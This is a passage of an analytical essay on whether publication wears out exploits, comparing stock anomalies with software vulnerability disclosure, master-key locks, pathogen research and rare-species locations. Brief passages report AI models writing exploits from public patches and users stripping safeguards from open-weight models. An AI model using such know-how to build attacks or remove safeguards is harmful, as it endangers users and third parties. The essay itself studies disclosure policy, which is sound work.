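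Falck and colleagues tried to separate the effect of investors learning about an anomaly from the effect of luck in the original results. They built four measures of how easily investors could trade on an anomaly, such as the size of the companies involved, and another set to capture overfitting, which means tuning a rule to accidents in the data. Anomalies declined more if their formulas needed more than two operations, or if their original success depended on a few stocks. To measure this dependence, they removed the 0.1% of observations that had contributed most to the profit and recalculated the Sharpe ratio. In another test, they repeatedly removed a random tenth of the stocks.

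Publication year and the overfitting measures together explained 45% of the variation. Adding the ease-of-trading measures raised this only to 47%. On their own, those measures explained 11%. Anomalies involving larger companies declined more, as expected if investors were trading on them. Falck and colleagues conclude that both arbitrage and overfitting played a part.

These percentages describe why returns declined more for some anomalies than for others, not what caused the average decline. If investors had cut the return on every anomaly by exactly 40% after publication, arbitrage would have caused a large decline without explaining any of the variation. The ease-of-trading measures also show only that investors could have traded cheaply, not that they did. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust complicated anomalies, but it is weaker evidence of how much publication reduced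 returns on average.

Falck and colleagues also found that the decline began about a year and a half before publication, which matches when drafts circulate. They thought the fall might be too fast for arbitrage to explain. McLean and Pontiff estimated a slower decline, which would have given traders more time to respond.

### Signals that nobody had published

Another way to isolate the effect of publication is to follow signals that worked in the same data but never appeared in a journal. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, generated such signals mechanically by combining 242 variables, almost all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. Some ratios divided one variable by another, such as debt by sales, and others divided the change in one variable by the previous level of another.

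*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* compares published predictors with signals mined from accounting ratios. For each published predictor, the mined signals were the ratios with t-statistics above 2 in the original study's sample period, about 6,000 per predictor. All returns were rescaled to average 100 basis points a month in that period. Afterwards, the published predictors earned 53 basis points a month and the mined signals earned 51. Returns for both groups declined over the first five years, then levelled off for about five more.

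The strongest challenge to the idea that publication caused much of the decline is that the unpublished signals did not keep clearly more of their returns than the published ones.

Luck alone does not explain why the two groups look alike. Chen and colleagues also mined stock tickers, the codes that identify companies on an exchange. One portfolio might buy companies whose tickers start with A and sell short those starting with B. Some of these portfolios had t-statistics above 2 but earned about nothing afterwards. The accounting signals kept half their returns, so they must have contained real information. The researchers also ranked the accounting signals by their returns over the previous 30 years. The strongest group lost only 17% of its return in the following year, which suggests that the longer decline was mostly real too.

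Equal declines could still have different causes. Suppose luck accounted for 25 points of the mined signals' 49-point fall, but only 12 points of the published predictors' 47-point fall. True returns would then have fallen by 24 points for the mined signals and 35 for the published predictors, and publication could explain the 11-point difference. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only mined signals whose t-statistics were within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average returns were within 30%. The results were similar.

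### Publication and faster markets arrived together

If the decline in the unpublished signals was real, cheaper and faster trading is an obvious possible cause. Chen and colleagues found that the 20 types of accounting signal that worked best from 1963 to 1980 earned just as much, on average, from 1981 to 2004, but only about 40% as much after 2004.

A regression gives a similar result. Without adjustment for calendar time, returns on most published predictors fell by about 43 points out of 100 after the original samples ended. When Chen and colleagues added a term for the years after 2004, that term accounted for 57 points and the post-sample fall shrank to 3. Read literally, this means that the studies had little effect on returns once the date was taken into account.

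But the effects of publication and technology are hard to tell apart. In this data set, the original samples end in February 2000 on average. If publication followed 56 months later, as it did for McLean and Pontiff's predictors, the average publication date would be October 2004. Chen and colleagues date the spread of high-speed internet to December 2004, so a term for the years after 2004 can pick up both effects. For example, signals based on growth in a company's total assets were as profitable in 1981–2004 as before, but earned only about a third as much after 2004, the year Titman, Wei and Xie published a related study of corporate investment and stock returns.

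The data are also too noisy to date the decline of any single predictor. A typical long-short portfolio's monthly return has a standard deviation of 350 basis points, so its average over five years, or 60 months, has a standard error of 350 ÷ √60, or about 45 basis points. A fall from 70 to 35 basis points would be smaller than that error. Chen and colleagues tried splitting each predictor's history at the end of its original sample, at the end of 2004, and at the date that best fitted the data. Average returns fell by about half or more with all three splits, so the comparison could not identify the cause.

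McLean and Pontiff partly avoid the problem by comparing published and unpublished anomalies within the same month. But many of the unpublished anomalies were still in their original sample periods, so luck may have inflated their returns and made the published ones look worse.

### Did arbitrage spread to the mined signals?

The mined signals may not be a clean comparison group, because publishing one signal can also make others less profitable. Suppose a study shows that companies whose assets grow quickly later have poor returns, and investors start selling those companies' shares short. The prices fall closer to what the shares are worth. Hundreds of mined signals based on growth in factories, inventories or debt then become less profitable too, even though no journal had mentioned them, because they pick out many of the same companies.

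Chen and colleagues tested this by removing every mined signal whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with those of the matching published predictor. The result barely changed. A mined signal could still resemble another published predictor, so they also separated the signals that had a correlation above 0.50 with any existing one. They also used five components that summarised the movements of all existing predictors to catch signals that resembled a combination of several predictors.

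Signals unlike the published predictors did slightly worse as a group than similar ones, but they should have held up better if arbitrage had spread from the published predictors to similar signals. The dissimilar signals with the highest t-statistics performed about as well as the published predictors.

This evidence against the overlap argument is considerable but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues counted a predictor as existing only if its original sample ended no later than that of the study under comparison. A ratio that resembled nothing known in 1980 could still appear in a 1996 paper, and investors could then trade on it. Mining the data available in 1980 would already have uncovered anomalies that journals published over the next few decades, so many mined signals may have counted as unpublished at first and been published, in substance, later. The 0.50 cut-off also allows moderate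 overlap among the signals counted as dissimilar.

Chen and colleagues are cautious about both points in the conclusion of a newer version of the paper, which the blogger himaginary (2026) quotes. They write that published ideas account for the mined signals "to a significant extent" and that the overlap needs more systematic study. They also say that noise makes it hard to separate the effects of publication from those of technological change.

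Investors can also know about a signal that has not been published. Hedge funds could buy the same accounting database and run the same search, and computers made this cheaper every year. If they found the signals this way, their trading would have reduced the returns on mined signals, and perhaps those on published ones too, independently of publication.

Chen and colleagues weakened one argument that publication should have no effect, namely that anomalies reward investors for bearing risk. They read the original papers and found that 34 of 173 predictors were explained by risk. Returns on these should have held steady, or even risen if more investors began to avoid the risky stocks. But they fell by about 66% after the original samples ended, compared with 43% for the other predictors. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the decline in the risk-based group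 is clear. Either the risk-based explanations were wrong and the returns came from mispricing, or the reward for risk did not last.

### The missing decline abroad

Most of the original studies used US data, but investors anywhere could read them. In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) therefore followed 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets. Using more than two million monthly observations, each of one anomaly in one country, they found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States.

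Jacobs and Müller conclude that anomalies tend to be real mispricings, and that barriers to arbitrage may keep national markets separate. A fund that can borrow and sell short thousands of shares in New York may find this expensive or illegal elsewhere, so fewer people there can profit from the same published knowledge.

A decline only in the US is hard to explain by a cause that operated everywhere. Computers and fast internet connections spread around the world, so on their own they should have lowered returns in other countries too. But some improvements in trading were specific to the US, such as the switch from fractions to decimals in share prices in 2001. We would therefore expect a US-only decline if American investors traded on the studies, but also if American markets became more efficient for other reasons.

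The lack of a reliable decline also does not prove that returns held steady. Smaller markets have fewer stocks, which makes portfolio returns more volatile and changes harder to detect. In eight foreign markets between 2002 and 2018, the Sharpe ratios of the anomalies Falck and colleagues studied averaged only 11% of the original US level. A simple correction for the number of stocks raised that to 41%, and a more elaborate one to 73%. Many of those years came after publication, so the figures cannot show whether foreign returns had once been higher.

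### How much to attribute to publication

Research from 2025 and 2026 has added evidence about the mechanism, but researchers still don't agree on how much of the decline publication caused. Ivković and Zekhnini found that prices began to react to the figures behind published anomalies within days of the figures' release, which is hard to explain by luck in the original data.

Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, offer a reason why publication might have had only a limited effect. An investor who holds the whole market and uses a new anomaly's past returns to decide how much to invest in it will often choose the wrong proportion. Across 177 anomalies, the average benefit after publication was close to zero once the researchers adjusted for market movements. Most readers of a single study would therefore have had little reason to act on it. Investors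 who combined many anomalies could still profit, but in the researchers' model they would trade too cautiously to eliminate the returns.

The main estimates of publication's effect differ widely:

| Comparison | Fall, in percentage points of the original return |
|---|---|
| Chen and Zimmermann: total decline minus estimated luck | 38 |
| McLean and Pontiff: before and after publication | 32 |
| McLean and Pontiff: the same, comparing anomalies within each month | about 23 |
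| Chen and colleagues: extra fall after publication | 15 |
| Chen and colleagues: published predictors compared with mined signals | none |

The 38 points also include any effect of technology, so they are closer to an upper bound on publication's effect. The comparison with mined signals would understate that effect if it spread from published predictors to similar signals. The estimate of 15 points covers predictors without a risk-based explanation. Its standard error is 12 points, so it is compatible with anything from no effect to about 38 points.

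Comparisons of returns before and after publication give estimates of 15 to 32 percentage points, which imply that publication caused between a third and just over half of the total decline. That range seems the most reasonable, but the evidence is also compatible with a share close to zero or as high as three-quarters. It is hard to believe that publication had no effect, because short sellers and hedge funds traded more on anomalies afterward. It is still unknown how much their trades lowered returns, and how many of those trades they would have made without publication.

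## Why competition among traders differs from attacks on software

If publishing a stock anomaly roughly halves its return, publishing a software flaw or a jailbreak might seem likely to wear it out in the same way. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Publication informs more people who could exploit the discovery.
2. The more people exploit it, the less each of them gains, until nobody has a reason to continue.
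3. Publication therefore ends the exploitation.

Both premises hold reasonably well for stock anomalies. Elsewhere, any step of the argument can fail. Publication adds few exploiters if the people who would misuse the discovery already know it or lack the skill to use it. Additional exploiters reduce each other's gains only if they are competing for the same limited gains. Even if each exploiter gains less, harm may not fall, because many people may still find the smaller gain worth taking.

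### How traders compete away a gain

Suppose a share trades at $50 but is worth $51, so the mispricing, m, is $1. Only n traders know this. Each buys x shares, all of them together buy X, and every share they buy raises the price by a small amount λ. If everyone pays the final price, one trader's profit is

x(m − λX)

One more share earns the trader the remaining gap, m − λX, but it also adds λ to the price of all x shares. The trader stops buying when the two are equal, at m − λX = λx. The traders are alike, so X = nx, and therefore

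x = m ÷ ((n + 1)λ)

The traders together leave a mispricing of m ÷ (n + 1), and each earns m² ÷ ((n + 1)²λ). Gong and Liu (2011), in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*, derive the same order size and profit for the final round of trading among several insiders who all know a share's value.

The table shows the results if every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent.

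| Traders | Mispricing left | Profit per trader | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 cents | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 33.3 cents | $111,111 | $222,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 cents | $27,778 | $138,889 |
| 10 | 9.1 cents | $8,264 | $82,645 |

A lone trader stops buying when the price is halfway to its correct value, because buying more would make the whole purchase too expensive. Competing traders ignore the cost they impose on each other, so together they buy more and correct more of the mispricing. With ten traders, each earns about 3% of what the lone trader would have earned, and their combined profit is a third of the lone trader's.

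Total profit can still rise at first if the early traders are short of money, as in the earlier example of ten funds that became fifty. When price impact is constant, total profit peaks once traders have removed half the mispricing, and the ten funds did not have enough money to remove that much.

Competition also speeds up the correction. In Gong and Liu's model, a lone insider's information enters the price steadily over the whole trading period. If several insiders share the information and can trade very often, nearly all of it enters the price at once. This fits the change from slow drifts to quick jumps that Ivković and Zekhnini found after publication.

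The formula predicts more competition than markets show. A hundred traders would leave only 1% of a mispricing, whereas the anomalies McLean and Pontiff studied kept about 42% of their original returns after publication. Trading costs and risk explain part of the difference. Traders also need time to check that a signal is real. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (Bonacorsi, 2026) models a signal that fades while the trader gathers evidence. Suppose a trader picks from 100 candidates, wants a 90% chance of recognising a real signal, and accepts a 5% risk of being fooled. Even a signal that starts with a very good Sharpe ratio of 2 must then have a half-life of at least about seven years for the trader to confirm it in time.

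### Attacks that leave the opening in place

Traders remove a mispricing by exploiting it, but an attacker who breaks into one computer leaves the same flaw on every other computer that runs the program. If a thousand gangs learn of a flaw in a million machines, the last gang to start can still break into most of them.

Some attacks are rivalrous, meaning that one attacker's success reduces what another can gain. Two thieves cannot both steal the same cryptocurrency. A spy who has been quietly reading a ministry's email may lose access if the flaw is published and clumsier criminals use it, alerting the ministry. Disclosure would then reduce the spy's gain, much as it reduces a hedge fund's profit. But the criminals may also break into hundreds of companies that the spy would have left alone, so total exploitation and harm to third parties could both rise.

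Attackers can also draw in more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts newcomers faster when more people are already attacking it. In another version of the model, each active attacker's pull on newcomers weakens over time. Both are the reverse of the market model, in which each new trader leaves less for the next one.

### When disclosure lowers the damage

Attackers do not use up a flaw by exploiting it, so the effect of disclosure depends on how quickly owners repair their machines. In a simple model, the attackers who already know about a flaw do one unit of harm per day while every machine is exposed. If the flaw stays secret and the attacks continue at the same rate until the machines are replaced after T days, the total harm is T units.

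Now suppose someone discloses the flaw on the first day, together with a patch. The number of attackers rises k-fold, and the share of machines still exposed halves every h days. On day t, that share is 2^(−t/h), so the harm on that day is k × 2^(−t/h). Adding up all the days gives

k ∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/h) dt = kh ÷ ln 2

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so the average machine stays exposed for about 1.44 times h. Disclosure lowers total harm only if

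kh ÷ ln 2 < T

Patching speed can determine whether disclosing the same flaw does more or less harm than keeping it secret. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* puts the half-life of vulnerabilities at 36 days on Microsoft systems and 369 days on network appliances. Suppose disclosure multiplies the attackers by ten, and the flaw would otherwise stay secret for three years, causing one unit of harm a day, or 1,095 units in total. On the Microsoft systems, disclosure causes 10 × 36 ÷ 0.693, or about 519 units, less than half the harm of secrecy. On the network appliances, it causes about 5,324 units, nearly five times the harm of secrecy. The tenfold increase and three-year secret are only illustrative, since attack rates and the time flaws stay secret vary greatly.

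Steady halving is also too optimistic. If vulnerabilities on Microsoft systems halved every 36 days, fewer than 0.1% would remain after a year, but Cyentia found about 15%. If owners never patched those machines, that 15% alone would suffer 10 × 0.15 × 1,095, or about 1,640 units of harm, over three years. This reverses the result, because secrecy would have caused less harm across all the machines.

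Other data show the same slowdown. The security company Qualys found 85% of vulnerable systems unpatched at disclosure, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Those figures imply a half-life of about 15 days at first and 47 days later. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* puts the overall half-life at 159 days in data from more than 500 organisations, with a long tail of flaws that stay open for more than a year. These averages cover minor flaws as well as urgent ones. Owners tend to patch faster when attackers are very active, so a high k can shorten h.

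If AI doubled the speed of both attacks and patching, the effects would cancel in this formula, because 2k × h/2 equals kh. But *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an equal speed-up can still increase successful attacks. In the paper's model, AI also makes new vulnerabilities appear faster, so defenders have to divide limited capacity among more flaws while attackers have more targets.

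### If the secret leaks, or attackers never find it

The comparison with T assumes that attackers already know about the flaw and that the public never finds out. If the secret leaks after T days, the wave of attacks that follows disclosure is only delayed. The total harm is T + kh ÷ ln 2, which is always more than if the flaw had been disclosed on the first day.

If no attacker knows about the flaw, on the other hand, silence may do no harm at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares the options for a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. Let p be the probability that attackers later find it independently, C_priv the damage they do before the public learns of it, and C_pub the damage after that. Disclosure causes C_pub for certain, while silence causes both kinds of damage with probability p. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected damage only if

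p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

With the figures above and steady halving, C_priv is 1,095. For the Microsoft systems, C_pub is 519, so disclosure is better if the probability of rediscovery is above 32%. For the network appliances, the threshold is 83%. Rescorla deliberately made the calculation favour disclosure by assuming that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, although another researcher might find it and report it.

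### What a fix changes

So far, we have assumed that the patch is ready on the day of disclosure. If the maker still needs d days to write it, all the machines stay exposed to the larger group of attackers for those d days, which adds kd units of harm. Telling only the maker and waiting for the patch before publishing adds d units, because only the original attackers know about the flaw. Waiting therefore saves (k − 1)d units, or 810 units if there are ten times as many attackers after disclosure and the patch takes 90 days.

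The next table applies this to the Microsoft systems, again assuming steady halving every 36 days.

| What the finder does | Units of harm |
|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret for three years | 1,095 |
| Publishes at once, with a patch ready | 519 |
| Publishes at once, 90 days before the patch | 1,419 |
| Tells the maker, then publishes with the patch on day 90 | 609 |
| Tells the maker, then publishes 30 days after the patch | 404 |

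In this example, publishing without a patch is worse than three years of secrecy, and coordinated disclosure is much better than either. The extra 30 days help because about 44% of the machines are patched before the number of attackers rises.

That last advantage disappears if attackers work out the flaw from the patch. The danger is greatest when a fix becomes public long before it reaches the devices that need it. *Aftershock* (2026) measured the delay between a fix appearing in the public source code of Linux, on which Android is built, and its arrival on Google's Pixel phones. The sample contained only eight pairs of a phone model and a vulnerability. The median delay was 181 days, and none of the phones received the fix within 60 days, so anyone reading the source code would have had months to attack them.

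### Who learns something useful

The single number k leaves out a lot about who the attackers are and what they can do. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework covers much of this, starting with what attackers would know if nobody published. If they could make the discovery themselves or learn it from each other, publication helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify publishing by arguing, as they often do, that another group would soon publish the same result, because every group in a field could use that excuse. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

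Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. A publication may contain everything an attack requires, or it may be useless without a laboratory and years of training. Even research meant for defenders can help attackers, since a description of how a detector works also shows them what to avoid.

Defenders need a fix that works and is practical to spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor with one repair. If a fix requires millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits, publishing the flaw may give them a warning they cannot act on.

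Publication makes the greatest difference to people who could apply a discovery but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers gain little because they could make the discovery themselves, and the least capable because they cannot use it. A ready-made tool extends the zone to people with hardly any skill. A discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could make extends it to very capable groups.

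Suppose that 10 expert groups already know about a flaw, another 200 could exploit it after reading a description, and 5,000 amateurs could exploit it only with a ready-made tool. Publishing a description raises the number of attackers from 10 to 210, so k is 21. Publishing the tool raises it to 5,210, so k is 521. Publishing the description causes less total harm than keeping the flaw secret for three years if the number of exposed machines halves in less than 36 days. If the tool is published, the number would have to halve in less than a day and a half. Each amateur would probably do less damage than an expert group, so the real difference between publishing a description and publishing a tool may be smaller, but that difference explains why finders often hold back working exploits.

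Shevlane and Dafoe expect publishing AI research to favour attackers more often than disclosing software vulnerabilities does, mainly because fixes are harder to find and spread. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can remove without losing something useful. Detection software could help, but it might have to monitor private calls, and developers can train a system to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

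Open-weight models add another difficulty. The owner of a vulnerable computer wants to install the patch because the owner would suffer from an attack, but someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model has every reason to keep the unsafe version. For such users, the halving time is effectively infinite. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users can also remove safeguards or train a model further to give it new dangerous abilities.

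### Master keys

Mechanical locks show what happens when the fix for a flaw is expensive to install widely. Many offices and apartment buildings have locks that open with either an individual key or a master key. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) described how anyone with one lock and its key could work out the master key for the whole building. The method required fewer than 50 tests of the lock, fewer than ten blank keys and a metal file, and it left no evidence.

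In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recalls that most of the locksmiths who sent him angry letters complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. These complaints are easier to reconcile if "everyone" means locksmiths. Darlington, a former locksmith, says in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that the trade taught the method in its courses. Some burglars and students knew it too, but a resentful tenant with a key may not have. Such people belong to the middle group that publication helps most.

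Building owners also didn't know about the weakness. Blaze heard that the industry had known about it for more than half a century without warning its customers. Some lock designs resisted the attack, and customers who knew about the problem might have bought them, so the harm from secrecy grew with every new building.

Replacing locks is much slower than updating software. If publication led owners to replace half the remaining weak locks every ten years, the average weak lock would stay in use for about another 14 years. Publication would then do less harm than another 50 years of secrecy only if the number of people copying master keys rose by a factor of less than about 3.5. Blaze first circulated the details privately among lock, police and security specialists, and published after seeing signs that the details were spreading underground. Such spread reduces the value of continued secrecy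 but not the cost of replacing the locks.

### Dangerous pathogens

Publishing research on pathogens may help only a few people with the necessary skills and equipment, but one of them could cause a pandemic. The number of attackers is therefore a poor measure of the possible harm. Misuse is not rivalrous either, since one attacker's release of a virus does not protect anyone from another's.

In late 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board reviewed two draft papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people it had infected, but it did not spread from person to person. The researchers had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among humans. The board first advised the journals to remove details that could help someone misuse the research (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance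 Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In March 2012 it reversed that advice, voting unanimously for full publication of a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other.

For pathogens, evolution is another possible source of rediscovery, because the same virus might emerge naturally. In 2013 the US health department adopted criteria for funding H5N1 research, including a requirement that the virus could evolve in nature. Epstein considers this the most important criterion. If a virus would almost certainly never arise in nature, preparing for it brings little benefit, and the research itself creates the danger. Epstein criticises the 2024 US policy for omitting the requirement.

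In 2013, California health researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis. They withheld its genetic sequence because the available antitoxins did not appear to work against it. According to Branswell, the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin was ready. Ron Fouchier, who had led some of the H5N1 research, asked why the team could not have delayed the whole publication until then.

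CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that later tests showed an existing antitoxin blocked the toxin after all. Government scientists who knew of the early results had already published the sequence in December 2014. The geneticist Paul Keim praised the decision to keep the sequence from the public, but thought the California team should have shared it confidentially with other researchers. Other scientists had to sequence the genome again before they could study it, so withholding the data from everyone also slowed the search for a treatment.

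### The locations of rare species

Competition alone doesn't make publication safe. Collectors of rare animals and plants compete, since each orchid one collector takes leaves one fewer for the others, but publishing a rare orchid's location still puts it at risk.

Suppose a colony of 200 orchids produces ten new plants a year, and the only collector who knows the site takes ten a year. The colony survives, and the collector has a reason to leave enough plants for the future. After a journal publishes the coordinates, 20 collectors arrive and each tries to take ten. Leaving plants behind now only benefits a rival, and the colony can disappear within a year. Exploitation then ends, as the market argument predicts, but only because the orchids are gone.

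Biologists reported a similar case in *Science* in 2006, in which a gecko from south-eastern China became sought after in the pet trade as soon as scientists described it, and then vanished from the place where they had found it. No patch can restore a lost population, but biologists can often limit the risk by publishing a rough location and giving the exact coordinates only to the people who protect the site.

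## Attacks on software before and after a flaw is disclosed

Researchers have used decoy computers, antivirus records and public catalogues of flaws to measure how disclosure changes attacks on software. Most find that attacks rise after disclosure, but they disagree about how much, and security firms publish very different figures for how soon the attacks begin.

### The life of one vulnerability

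Windows once had a flaw in how it handled shortcuts, the small files that open a program stored elsewhere. A specially made shortcut could make Windows run a hostile program automatically. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, traced malicious files linked to this flaw back to 13 February 2008. The flaw became public about 29 months later, on 17 July 2010, and exploit code appeared in public databases the next day. Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems, was one of the programs that used the flaw.

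Bilge and Dumitras describe the life of such a flaw as a series of events. A programmer makes a mistake, and the software's maker ships it. Attackers find it, build an exploit and use it quietly against chosen targets. Later the maker learns of the flaw, and then the public does. Antivirus firms release signatures, which are patterns that identify the exploit, and the maker releases a patch. The flaw's life ends when the last vulnerable machine has the patch, which can take years. The order varies, and outsiders can rarely tell when the attackers or the maker first found the flaw, so researchers have to measure from the dates they can see.

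Under coordinated disclosure, the software's maker checks the finder's report, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a fix. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for flaws and passes them to the makers. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The flaw gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed flaws, around the time of release.

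Installation then depends on the owners. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison in which silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for updates that users had to install themselves. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Some patches also fail to remove the flaw completely, as about 7% did in an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes.

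### How a patch reveals the flaw

Anyone can compare a program before and after a patch. Suppose the patch for the FFmpeg flaw described earlier rejects any frame with more than 65,535 slices. An attacker who reads the new line of code knows to try a frame with 65,536. When the source code is secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which is harder but still narrows the search to the parts that changed.

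*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) provides early evidence that attackers learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after a flaw and its patch were released together. Arora and colleagues conclude that the patch gave attackers information that the public notice did not. Only 44 of the 328 flaws in the study attracted any attacks, so the averages come from few cases. Software makers may also have hurried to patch the flaws that were easiest to attack, which would produce the same difference.

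Attackers gain from studying a patch only if they expect many owners to install it late. Arora and colleagues make this point about their results. It explains why a patch can increase attacks for a while even though it makes each updated machine safe.

AI has made it much faster to turn a patch into an exploit. Lbath and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Google Project Zero's 30-day wait before publishing details therefore gives owners less protection than it used to.

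### Ten months of secret attacks

Ordinary antivirus software cannot count zero-day attacks as they happen, because it has no signature for an exploit that nobody has reported. Bilge and Dumitras, researchers at the antivirus company Symantec, searched old records instead. Symantec had a log of programs downloaded by consenting customers, with 32 billion reports from 11 million computers. The researchers listed the publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows software, found the antivirus signatures linked to each one, and identified the files those signatures had caught. They then looked up when each file first appeared in the log, and counted a zero-day attack if that was before the flaw became public.

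They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 11 had no earlier reports of zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. (The start and disclosure dates in the paper are about 360 days apart on average, so 312 may be slightly low even for this sample.) Fifteen of the flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which fits attackers who choose their victims and try to avoid notice.

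The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used in secret, and most flaws are not in that group. It therefore doesn't measure how many flaws attackers find before the public does. The true average for these flaws is probably higher, because the log began in February 2008 and an attack that started in 2006 would seem to start in 2008. The first file linked to the Windows shortcut flaw dates from the log's first month, so attackers may have been using that flaw for longer.

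The search also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported. Many of those exploits changed form with each copy, so the file that the antivirus software caught did not match the one in the log. Other attackers hid their exploits in documents, which the log did not cover, or attacked too few organisations to show up. The method may also overcount attacks, because it treats every file that a signature caught as an attack on the flaw linked to that signature. That assumption may be wrong for large families of malicious programs that spread in several ways.

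### How much attacks increase after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras report that after disclosure, attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of distinct malicious files appearing each day by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

The upper ends of these ranges are doubtful. The researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure, but afterward they counted detections by antivirus software, which by then had signatures for the exploits. Some of the jump must come from this change. The study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so it could not show how attacks would have developed without disclosure. A large increase is still plausible, since criminals had an incentive to copy exploits that had already worked.

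The first attackers to exploit a flaw appear to expect it to become less useful to them once it is disclosed. In 2011, attackers sent the exploit file they used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. Some buyers of secret flaws pay in instalments and stop paying if a patch appears.

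Arora and colleagues did have a comparison group. They used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspect. The honeypots recorded all incoming traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers searched the recordings for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret at the time of the recordings, so the researchers could compare attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and patched flaws.

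Publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, relative to the change over the same periods for flaws that stayed secret. Nearly all of this increase came from the first three of eight comparisons, each with a standard error of about two attacks a day. An increase is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

The estimates for patches are even less stable. In the same set of comparisons, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. But in a regression that adjusted for fixed differences between flaws, patched flaws drew 0.17 more attacks a day than published flaws without a patch. Arora and colleagues prefer a more detailed model that also accounts for how much time had passed. In that model, attacks on an already public flaw dropped when a patch arrived, then slowly rose. If the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then declined.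 Honeypots mostly record attackers who scan the internet at random, so the study provides little evidence about spies who pick a particular ministry or company.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through channels that limited the information. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, increased the share of target systems they reached, and raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. According to a summary for a course at Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers concentrated their activity earlier and lost interest in the flaw sooner.

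This is consistent with the large increases that Bilge and Dumitras found. Both groups of flaws in the 2015 study became known in some form, so it measures the effect of how a finder discloses a flaw, not of disclosure itself. The same number of attacks can also do more harm if they come earlier, because fewer owners have installed the patch. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out at the same time. That has become more important in 2026, because defenders must divide their attention among far more flaws.

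### Whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster

Supporters of disclosure accept that it brings more attacks, but argue that it also forces software makers to fix flaws they would otherwise neglect. Arora, Telang and two co-authors tested this argument in 2005, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They concluded that early disclosure led makers to release patches sooner, and that makers responded faster when CERT/CC made the disclosure. Telang and Wattal found in the same year that software companies lost market value when someone announced a flaw in their products, which gives makers a financial reason to care.

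In a 2004 theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu argued that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication is the best policy. A fixed period of secrecy gives the software's maker time to write a patch, and shortening that period pushes the maker to write it sooner. Current deadlines follow the same logic. The Zero Day Initiative gives makers 120 days, and its yearly medians of 96 to 119 days all fall just inside that limit. Makers may be working to the deadline, or patches may take roughly that long to write. Google's Chrome team is much faster with its own browser, fixing reports from outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 44 days in 2025.

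### More than twice as many disclosures in 2026

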